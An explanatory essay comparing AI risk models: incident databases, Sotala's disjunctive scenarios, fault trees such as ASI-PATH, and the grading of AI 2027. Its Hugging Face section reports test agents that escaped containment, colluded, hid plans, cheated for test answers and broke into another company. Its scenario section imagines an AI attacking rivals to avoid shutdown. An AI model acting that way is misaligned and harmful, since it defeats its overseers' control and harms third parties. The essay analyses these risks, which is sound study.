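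Scott and Yampolskiy gave a better reason to expect worse failures. As systems become more capable, people give them larger tasks, so the same kind of failure has larger consequences. A program that writes a bad joke harms nobody, but one that fails to protect a national power grid could harm millions. This argument is based on how people use AI, so researchers can check it without making assumptions about how a superintelligence thinks.

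### The AI Incident Database

A public collection, the AI Incident Database, soon replaced the hand-made list. Its purpose is to record harms and near harms from AI in use, much as accident databases do in aviation. Anyone can submit a report, and editors index it.

The record has grown quickly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found 92 incidents in it, and by the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached 1618. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October 2025 has 101 new incident numbers, from 1153 to 1253. The next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) has 108, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July has 148. The number of incidents editors added in a three-month period therefore rose by 47% in nine months, but that number depends partly on how many people submit reports and how fast the editors work.

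The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to collect incidents from the news. In mid-2026 it held about 16,358 incidents and hazards, ten times as many as the database had listed. According to the OECD, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This favours the explanation that AI is now more widely used and more often in the news, though a share of news stories is a poor substitute for a failure rate. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of times people used AI, which nobody records.

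The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three classifications, none of them Scott and Yampolskiy's. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts harms for policymakers, for instance by the sector where the AI was used. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) calls these the two most prominent. The third, the MIT scheme, grew out of Yampolskiy's eight cells and can be used to compare the risks that authors write about with the incidents that people report.

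| | Risks in published documents, 2026 | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by an AI | 42% | 71% |
| Caused by humans | 38% | 28% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |

The second column covers the 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database page for the MIT scheme. The last row is weak evidence of where danger arises, because the database was set up to record harm from deployed systems.

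In 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* found some degree of malice in only eight of the 92 incidents, or 9%. The database's own page gives the share of intentional incidents as 42%, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which probably covers a larger and later set, gives it as 51%. "Intentional" is broader than "malicious", so the three figures are not strictly comparable. In the tracker's data, however, the intentional share has risen every year since 2021, while the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year. Of the 426 incidents in the domain of malicious use, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

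This partly supports Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's prediction that deliberate misuse would increase. But it counts against using their generalisation to predict what will go wrong, because when a criminal uses AI to make a fake video that deceives a victim, the AI has done what its user wanted.

Nobody has properly tested the forecast of rising severity, because raters do not agree on how severe an incident is. Language models now classify the tracker's incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of them against two human experts on ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts' agreement on severity was 0.31. Several models agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' agreement was low and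 ten incidents are too few to show much.

Public collections also miss incidents that happen inside companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the research non-profit METR documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. METR could compile the list because four developers had given it non-public information.

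### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agents were its own. The AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 1604.

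Two fuller accounts appeared on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, found that roughly 700 agents had communicated and worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that was never intended for release and was running with reduced safeguards. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

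OpenAI named several causes. Training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, and agents adopted goals from one another. They also rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The attack did not improve their scores. People also made mistakes. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

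The evidence is strongest for the week of the attack. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the explanation of how the model came to behave this way rests mainly on OpenAI's own work. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes a US congressman who called the incident unprecedented but said he could not be sure because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

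In Yampolskiy's classification, the incident fits best in cell c, a mistake made before deployment, because the model had no public users and OpenAI's training had taught it to cheat. It could also go in cell a, danger created on purpose, because OpenAI deliberately told the agents to hack a test target and weakened their safeguards so they could. Cell g, where an AI becomes dangerous independently, is also possible, because the agents talked one another into goals that nobody had set.

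Cell c points to a useful remedy, which is to stop rewarding cheating during training. It does not show that the harm also came before deployment. Yampolskiy's division by time suggests that testing before release can catch dangers that arise early. In this case the test provided the opportunity for the attack, so the test itself needed protection. As with the blackout, the grid cannot combine two causes, here a tendency to cheat and a way out of isolation.

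In Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 grid, the incident resembles the young AI, which its creators confine to their own computers but which escapes and hides. The Indian Express reports that the agents tried to keep their plans secret. About 700 agents were involved, so the incident belongs in the column for several agents. This places it in the cell for a hidden AI with several agents, which the grid leaves empty.

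The column is a strength of the grid. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone, so the case meets the condition that a single AI could not have posed the same risk. The involvement of several agents can easily be missed when classifying the case. The machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), which dates from a month before METR's report, describes a single agent.

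The row is less convincing because it describes a young AI that escapes to survive and gain power, while these agents were trying to get the answers to a test. Someone who took the row literally would look for signs of a plan to take over the world and miss agents that break into other people's computers to score well.

The ASI-PATH fault tree in Barrett and Baum's 2017 paper works back from a catastrophe through the conditions that must occur together, including a takeoff, a failure to contain the AI and unsafe goals. In July 2026, containment failed and the agents were pursuing something their designers did not want. But no AI had improved itself into a superintelligence, and none had a decisive strategic advantage. Without those conditions, the AND gates block the path to the top of the tree, which correctly indicates that there was no global catastrophe.

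This makes the tree the best of the three for treating the incident as a near miss, because it separates the barriers that failed from the conditions that never arose. It also shows how a small failure can help estimate the risk of a large one, by supplying evidence about a single branch. The evidence is discouraging, since OpenAI repaired the affected system by 8 July and agents regained internet access the same day. But it does not give a probability, because nobody has published how many comparable tests stayed contained, and OpenAI had not designed its isolation to contain a superintelligence.

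The tree leaves out the actual harm to Hugging Face, which fell far below its threshold. It also leaves out how these agents became more powerful without a takeoff, by pooling the work of hundreds of separate runs. If a much larger group caused a catastrophe this way, the tree would not include it.

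## Scenario analysis and the many routes to catastrophe

Sotala (2016) had already described such a group in *AI risk model*, noting that its members need not be individually superintelligent if they coordinate better than people can. The post was the third in a series on how AI could cause a catastrophe. Sotala later expanded the series into a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018).

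He was answering critics who said that an AI catastrophe requires a long chain of events, in which an AI escapes from its makers and grows powerful enough to take over the world before anyone notices. If each step is doubtful, the whole chain is very unlikely. For example, six independent steps with a 50% chance each have a joint chance of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala replied that the risk is "disjunctive", meaning there are several routes to disaster and any one could be enough. A safeguard that blocks one route leaves the others open. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he partly agreed with the critics. He thought the usual story did contain many specific assumptions, and he worried that researchers who concentrated on it would miss other stories.

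### The five branches

Sotala sorted the possibilities into five branches. A scenario takes one option from each.

| Branch | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the AI's advantage | Decisive or major |
| Capability at which the AI stops cooperating | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of its power | A sudden jump by one AI, a collective takeoff, a few crucial capabilities, or a gradual shift of power |
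| How it comes to act on its own | It escapes, people release it, or it stays confined but is in control in practice |
| Number of AIs | One or several |

**Size of the advantage.** Sotala thought an AI could cause a catastrophe without gaining the decisive strategic advantage that most earlier writers had asked about. For example, an AI that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would not dominate the world. He therefore introduced the major strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He kept the 2008 book's threshold of ten million deaths for a catastrophe. He added that a catastrophe of this size could lead to a worse one, because weakened governments would find it harder to coordinate against the next AI that got out of control.

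Sotala pointed out that waiting to carry out Bostrom's treacherous turn is risky for an AI if a rival AI may move first. If a rival will probably take over soon, Omohundro's chess robot is less likely to stay in operation by behaving well. If that chance falls to 2%, the robot should resist its owners even when resistance has only a 3% chance of success. An AI might also want just enough freedom to defend itself against stronger AIs, which takes less power than ruling the world. Most such early attempts would fail but could still kill many people, though survivors would learn of the danger.

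**Source of power.** One of three ways a single AI's power could jump suddenly is through a hardware overhang, in which computers become powerful enough to run a general AI before anyone knows how to write one. When somebody finds the right algorithm, cheap hardware can already run thousands or millions of copies.

In a speed explosion, AIs design faster computers, run on them, and so design the next generation sooner. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design and each new one doubles the AI's speed. The design times are then two years, one year, six months and so on, and ten generations take about four years in total. But Sotala noted that the process is slower if the AI needs people to make the hardware. If building each generation takes another six months, however fast the AI thinks, the same ten generations take about nine years.

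The third kind of jump is Good's intelligence explosion. In a discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* on the web forum LessWrong, a reader doubted that an explosion could happen without better hardware. Sotala answered that the best chess program of 2014 could beat the best one of 2006 with 2% of the older program's computing power. This is good evidence that better software can make up for a great deal of hardware, but weaker evidence for an explosion, since people wrote both programs.

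Power could also shift to AIs gradually. Companies automate work when machines do it better or more cheaply. Once narrow AI does most of the routine work, the remaining tasks need flexibility, so companies have a growing incentive to build general AI and let it make decisions. Large parts of society might come to depend on AIs that do not stay obedient. Later writers treated such slow build-ups as accumulative risk.

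In the 2018 chapter, Sotala added the concept of crucial capabilities. An AI could be dangerous without surpassing people at everything if it is good enough at something very destructive, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. He used this to answer critics who say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence is not a single quantity. A few abilities could make an AI dangerous, however one measures the rest. How much ability it needs depends on the world's defences, so better protection against disease would raise the threshold for a biological attack.

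The second post in Sotala's series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* discusses how an AI might come to act on its own. It gives more attention to people who might not want to confine an AI, though many had assumed that its makers would. A company might release an AI because its competitors have put AIs in charge of their businesses. The danger of a costly malfunction would hold back large established companies more than new ones with less to lose. Even large losses might not deter people. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, and financial companies went on trusting programs with enormous sums.

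Other motives are more personal. Some people might release an AI because they think it wrong to imprison one, or because they believe theirs is harmless. Someone dying or losing a war might release a dangerous AI because even a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. The chapter also considers criminals and terrorists.

An AI could take control without being released. People may stop checking its advice if it has always been good, and officials can avoid blame for mistakes by following it. Sotala gave the example of robots that point out enemy snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers always trust the robot, having a human pull the trigger is only a formality, and giving the robot a gun would change little.

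Sotala expected competition to produce several AIs unless special conditions let one AI keep its lead. The key discovery might be hard for competitors to guess, the hardware might be too expensive for most of them, governments might restrict who can build AI, or the takeoff might be very short.

Sotala thought people were more likely to be harmed in a conflict between rival AIs than to succeed in playing them off against each other, as some had hoped. Competition also discourages caution, because a developer who takes time over safety may lose to one who doesn't. And each extra project is another chance for confinement to fail. If ten projects each have a 5% chance of losing control of their AI, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

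### A scenario built from the branches

One possible scenario combines a major advantage, a low threshold for turning on people, cyberwarfare as the source of power, release by makers who think the AI is too weak to be dangerous, and the existence of several AIs.

Several companies sell AIs that defend computer networks. The AIs are poor at most other work, so their makers think they are harmless and connect them to customers' systems without confining them. Each has learned to keep as many networks as it can under its own protection. One of them is losing customers to a better product and predicts that its maker will soon withdraw it. An attack on its rivals would probably fail, but if it does nothing it will almost certainly be switched off, so it attacks. The rivals retaliate, and power, water and hospitals fail across many countries. More than ten million people die before engineers regain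 control several months later.

No AI in this story comes close to ruling the world or improves itself. The story resembles Sotala's example "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak AIs turn on humanity because each expects a stronger one to appear. His other three examples are the classic takeover by one escaped superintelligence, a gradual takeover, and a case in which Google's advisory AI makes the company the world's dominant power while officially remaining an adviser.

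The choices affect one another. If the AI in the story had no rivals, it would have much less reason to act while it was weak. A planner therefore cannot treat every combination as a separate danger of similar weight. At its finest division, Sotala's table has nine sources of power, nine ways of gaining autonomy, and two options in each of the other three branches, which makes 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. This number does not measure probability, because anyone can increase it by dividing an option in two. Splitting "escape" into escape by trickery and escape through a technical weakness adds combinations without making an escape more likely.

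### How much the disjunctive argument proves

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines the two kinds of model in this dispute. In a conjunctive model, a disaster D requires every condition (D = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ ... ∧ Cₖ), so it is at most as probable as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough (D = C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ ... ∨ Cₖ), so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition.

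Those limits are wide. Suppose there are four routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance.

| How the routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| All four happen in exactly the same circumstances | 10% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% |
| No two can happen together | 40% |

Sotala's routes are not independent. He stressed that a hardware overhang could start a speed explosion, which could start an intelligence explosion. Most of the routes also require somebody to build a general AI. Suppose the chance of that is 20%, and that each of the four routes then has an independent 50% chance. Each route has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 19%. Adding more routes that require general AI could never raise this above 20%.

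A bigger gap in the argument is that Sotala's routes are mostly ways of completing a single step toward catastrophe. For a catastrophe to occur, an AI that becomes powerful must also be able to act and must do something harmful. Each step can happen in several ways, but all of the steps are still required, much as the critics said.

Suppose an AI can become powerful by four independent routes at 10% each and gain autonomy by three independent routes at 20% each, and that a powerful, autonomous AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then

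(1 − 0.9⁴) × (1 − 0.8³) × 0.3 ≈ 5%.

If there were only one route at each of the first two steps, the result would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. On these invented figures, the alternatives make catastrophe about eight times as likely, but still unlikely. So Sotala was right that multiplying the probabilities of a single story underestimates the risk, but he did not show that the risk is high.

The same calculation can be used to compare safeguards. A perfect defence against escape would remove one of the three routes to autonomy and lower the total probability from 5% to 3.7%. Halving the chance that a powerful AI does harm would lower it to 2.5%, because every path to catastrophe includes that step. When catastrophe requires a chain of steps, blocking every route through one step is enough to prevent it, although Sotala wrote that people must deal with all the pathways.

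Measures that close one route to catastrophe may also open another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways that AI could go badly and finds that some call for more control, such as restricting access to the most capable models, while others, such as a concentration of power, call for wider access. Similarly, in Sotala's branches, regulation that limits the number of AIs gives careful developers more time but also makes it easier for a single AI or its owner to dominate.

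Sotala's scenarios drew another objection in 2016, when a critic on LessWrong complained that they left out ordinary software failures and everything people might do in response. A program trying to break out may crash or lose its memory like any other, and its operators may then repair it differently or leave it off. The critic compared the scenarios to a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws one punch and then stands still, and called an escape that needs everything to work at the first attempt "highly conjunctive". Sotala replied that analysts should first work out what would happen if nobody intervened and then look for places to intervene. He also asked whether the critic was assuming that only one AI would ever try to escape and that nobody would release one.

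Scenarios can reasonably leave out people's responses when the aim is to find places for safeguards, and the failure of one attempt matters less when there are many AIs. But scenarios that leave out the defenders cannot support an estimate of how often the attackers would succeed.

### The same risk in three forms

The argument about form continued after 2018, with more careful models on both sides. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith analysed the risk from power-seeking AIs in a 2021 report. According to the EA Forum, he used a conjunctive model, in which six conditions must all be true for an existential catastrophe to occur.

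Multiplying six probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have come true. If the six conditions are independent and each has a 60% chance, the product is 4.7%. If the first has a 60% chance and each later one has an 85% chance given those before it, the product is 27%. A person who lists many steps and forgets that success at one makes the next more likely can arrive at a probability close to zero for almost anything.

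Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied to Carlsmith in 2021, and in 2022 argued that ruin is likely because many routes lead to it. He put its probability within our lifetimes at more than 90%, counting only ruin caused by AIs with the wrong goals and excluding deliberate misuse. He argued that humanity avoids ruin only if several things all go right. The world has to allow enough time, researchers have to solve the technical problem of giving an AI safe goals, and the organisation that builds the AI has to tell a real solution from a false one.

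This is a conjunctive model of survival, so it has the same weakness as a conjunctive model of disaster. Soares himself pointed out that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. He remained pessimistic because he thought humanity had shown little competence, for instance in its response to COVID-19.

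The correlation between conditions can greatly change the estimated chance of survival. Suppose survival requires meeting three conditions, and humanity has a 30% chance of proving competent. If it does, it has a 90% chance of meeting each condition; otherwise, it has a 10% chance. The overall chance of meeting any one condition is then 34%. Treating the conditions as independent gives a survival chance of 0.34³, or about 4%, but the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³, or about 22%. Soares's conclusion therefore depends less on the length of his list than on his low opinion of human competence, which is a judgement about politics and institutions.

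A reader of Soares's argument noticed that it also took for granted that an early AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives a disjunctive argument for part of this premise. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would have many advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of several would be enough for it to outperform them quickly. This is plausible for scientific work, but defeating humanity also takes equipment, money or human helpers, which speed alone does not supply.

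The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) classified the ways humanity could survive. They described four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
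- **Oversight:** some AIs do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their four chances of failure, each given that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and his co-authors calculated this probability for several imaginary people with different opinions. The percentages in the middle columns are the chances that each story succeeds.

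| Opinion | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's and the strong optimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of more than 6,500 on the result. The table shows what an optimist has to believe, but it doesn't measure the actual risk. Cappelen and his co-authors argued that each story faces serious difficulties, so nobody should be confident in all four. They were also considering the next few thousand years, over which even a small yearly risk adds up.

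The stories Cappelen and his co-authors described support different policies, some of which conflict. A frightening accident might persuade governments to ban dangerous research, so safety work that prevents the accident might make a ban less likely. A later, more powerful AI might then get past the same safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors did not claim that people should let accidents happen. The argument depends on how often accidents lead to lasting bans, and they noted that air pollution and car crashes kill millions of people a year without causing one.

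All three kinds of model can describe the same risk. Suppose the chance that extremely powerful AI appears is 50%, the chance that it then has dangerous goals is 40%, and the chance that people then fail to stop it is 50%. In Carlsmith's model, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. A model based on survival stories instead adds up the ways humanity could survive: 50% because no such AI appears, 30% because it appears but its goals are safe, and 10% because people stop a dangerous one, for a total of 90%. The two results agree because catastrophe requires all three conditions, so humanity survives if any one is missing. The 10% risk could also be the sum of separate routes, such as 6% from accidents and 4% from malice.

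So the form of a model cannot settle whether the risk is high, but it can influence the person making the estimate. A long list of necessary steps makes a catastrophe look unlikely, while a long list of things that could go wrong makes it look inevitable. Estimating the risk both ways is a useful check. If someone gets a 1% chance of catastrophe by multiplying premises but can't find scenarios for avoiding it that add up to 99%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

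Critch and Tsimerman made the narrower claim that human survival requires preventing all five of the kinds of extinction they identified. They called this a tautology, and it is one, so it holds however likely each kind is and gives no reason to think that any of them is likely.

### Checking a scenario against events

Sotala's scenarios have no dates, so none of them can be ruled out just because it hasn't happened yet. An event can show that one of his routes is possible, as the break-in at Hugging Face did for escape through a technical weakness.

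The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027* (2025) to be easier to check. It describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, could have mistaken it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed.

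The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. The method is to write a detailed scenario, later check whether events are following it and how fast, and then adjust the rest of the forecast. The graders gave each numerical prediction a "pace", where 1 means progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

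Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the individual results.

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when a leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
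| Leading company's lead over its competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario started from a score of 72% on the software test and predicted a gain of 13 points, but the best AI had gained only 2.5. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, though the graders were very unsure about the size of the largest training runs. They also judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents became useful to programmers, while agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users.

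The 65% is less precise than it looks. The graders averaged over categories of prediction so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for how long a coding task AIs can complete is 0.66 using the curve that the group originally published, which contained an error, or 1.04 using a curve from the group's own model at the same speed. The AI Futures Project also conceded that its grade for how much AI speeds up AI research may be unfairly harsh. It had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so the total was still well below the forecast despite real progress during the year.

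The graders were also assessing their own predictions, a few of which were easy. They admitted that one long passage, on how companies train an AI to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. But they released the full list of numerical predictions and results, so others can check the grades.

In *AI 2027*, AIs progress from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. This adjustment assumes that events are following the same path at a different speed. The slower pace could be just a delay, but progress might also be heading for a plateau, and one year of grades is not enough to distinguish the two.

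Most importantly, the grades cover only 2025. Good predictions of revenue and test scores are evidence that Kokotajlo and his colleagues understand the AI industry, but they provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn against people. That part of the scenario matters most for catastrophic risk, and nobody has a track record of forecasting it.

### Detail and probability

A detailed scenario is easier to check than a vague one, but it is also less likely to come true. For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen cannot be higher than the probability that A happens, so adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more likely.

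Sotala's story about Google illustrates the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a plainer one that includes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI comes to dominate the world. If a fifth of such cases involve an AI that officially only gives advice, the chance of that version is 2%. If Google owns the AI in a tenth of those, the chance falls to 0.2%. Yet the last version is the easiest to imagine, because readers know the company and can picture its managers following advice that has never been wrong. *AI 2027* avoids one unnecessary detail by giving its leading company an invented name, OpenBrain, so the scenario doesn't fail just because a different company takes the lead.

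Critch and Tsimerman still had a good reason to write detailed stories. People in policy debates keep asking how AI could possibly kill everyone, and one coherent example answers that question even if its details are improbable. But it is a mistake to judge how likely a catastrophe is from the same story. The danger may not be small just because one story is improbable, since others may lead to the same end, and vivid detail is not evidence that the danger is large.

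A scenario specific enough to check will almost certainly be wrong as a whole. If the 15 numerical predictions in *AI 2027* had been independent and each had a 70% chance of coming true, the chance of all of them coming true would have been about 0.5%. It would therefore have been useless to test whether the whole scenario came true, and the graders did better to measure how far and in which direction each prediction missed.

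## Fault trees and influence diagrams

A scenario follows one chain of events, but a planner has to guard against many chains and know which steps they share. A fault tree puts all these chains in one diagram. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and its immediate causes underneath, then does the same for each cause, stopping at events simple enough to study separately. Barrett and Baum built ASI-PATH, the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model, this way, taking the method from fields such as nuclear power plant safety and the study of accidental nuclear war.

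### A reactor as an example

Suppose a nuclear reactor overheats only if both its main and backup cooling fail. An AND gate joins these two causes, because neither is enough alone. The backup fails if its pump breaks or has no electricity. An OR gate joins these causes, because either is enough.

The gates determine how to combine probabilities. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the chances that each cause stays absent and subtracts the result from 1. Say that the main cooling fails in 1% of years, that the pump breaks 2% of the times it is needed, and that the electricity is off 3% of those times. Then

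chance that the backup fails = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 4.9%

chance of overheating in a year = 0.01 × 0.049 ≈ 0.05%.

That is about once in 2,000 years. Engineers have records of broken pumps and power cuts, so they can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened at their plant.

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, and analysts have used them for decades to advise businesses and governments. Some boxes in a diagram stand for uncertain events and others for decisions. An arrow from one box to another means the first affects the probability of the second, though it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. At the reactor, an arrow might run from the decision to buy a second generator to the event "no electricity". If the generator lowers the chance of that event from 3% to 0.5%, the backup fails about 2.5% of the time and the yearly risk of overheating falls by half.

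A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), argued for formal methods partly because people judge risks badly without them. For example, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to worry less about the next one than people who see it as a disaster that almost happened.

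### Six conditions joined by AND

At the top of ASI-PATH is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. It requires six conditions.

1. A takeoff that ends in superintelligence is possible. Some critics doubt that people can build even a human-level AI, or that such an AI could design better ones.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the resulting superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
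4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe, as Hall and Waser hoped it would.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The first three conditions give a superintelligence the power to cause a catastrophe, and the last three lead it to use that power. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the arithmetic. All the gates at this level are AND gates, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities:

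P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier conditions holding. If all six are 0.5, the product is 1.6%. If all six are 0.9, it is 53%, so even someone who is 90% sure of each condition should regard the catastrophe as only slightly more likely than not. Moderate disagreement about every condition can therefore produce a 34-fold disagreement about the risk.

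The sixth condition may lower the estimate very little. Deterring an agent means convincing it that an action is against its interest, and Bostrom argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, P₆ is 1, and the other five conditions at 0.5 each give 3.1%, twice the earlier result. The condition makes more sense if the AI has an advantage over humanity but not over every other AI, since a rival might then retaliate. Baum and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they named another AI as a potential deterrent.

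### Routes to a seed AI

Barrett and Baum based the branch for the second condition largely on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It contains these kinds of seed AI:

- AI of a new design, not copied wholly from the human brain. This could be an AGI, perhaps one that emerges from a network of simpler AIs. It could also be the specialist in AI research that Bostrom described, a "neuromorphic" AI that imitates part of the brain, or some other design.
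- Whole brain emulation, a digital copy of an entire human brain. Researchers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a model of its network of neurons, and run the model as a simulation.
- Any other seed AI.

One successful project of any kind is enough to produce a seed AI, so the kinds combine as in an OR gate. The three steps of brain emulation combine as in an AND gate, because a scan is useless without the translation and the simulation. This difference matters for preventing a seed AI. If each step of brain emulation has a 50% chance of success, the emulation has a 12.5% chance, and halving the chance of a successful scan reduces that to 6.3%. If four independent new designs each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one seed AI is 34%, and halving the chance for one design reduces that only to 31%.

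The date of the first seed AI also affects the risk in two opposite ways. An early seed AI would run on slower hardware, so its takeoff might be slower and easier to contain, but researchers would have had less time to work out how to make it safe. Barrett and Baum discussed both effects in the text, but a fault tree has no natural way to show that one event makes a second less likely and a third more likely.

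### "Or" and "and" in the containment branch

Barrett and Baum defined containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The branch has two lines of defence. Takeoff limits keep an AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment keeps a superintelligent AI from gaining the advantage.

Barrett and Baum wrote that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" if superintelligence containment fails. Their next sentence begins with "In other words", but it describes an AI that takes off "and" is then not contained. The first sentence describes an OR gate and the second an AND gate. If each defence independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that containment fails is 75% with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate. Analysts multiply this probability by five others to estimate the risk of catastrophe, so in this example using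 OR instead of AND triples the estimate.

Containment fails only if both defences fail, so its definition requires "and". If the takeoff limits hold, there is no superintelligence to contain. If they fail but the second defence holds, the superintelligence never gains the advantage. Later in 2017, Baum and colleagues also described containment as working either by limiting self-improvement or by stopping a superintelligence from gaining the advantage.

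Barrett and Baum had used the same words in a draft of April 2016, so the "or" was not a last-minute slip. The mistake is easy to make in a fault tree, where most boxes describe something going wrong, so "or" between two safeguards becomes "and" between their failures. Baum and colleagues made a related mistake when they defined P₃ as the probability that the AI is contained, because their formula works only if P₃ is the probability that the AI is not contained.

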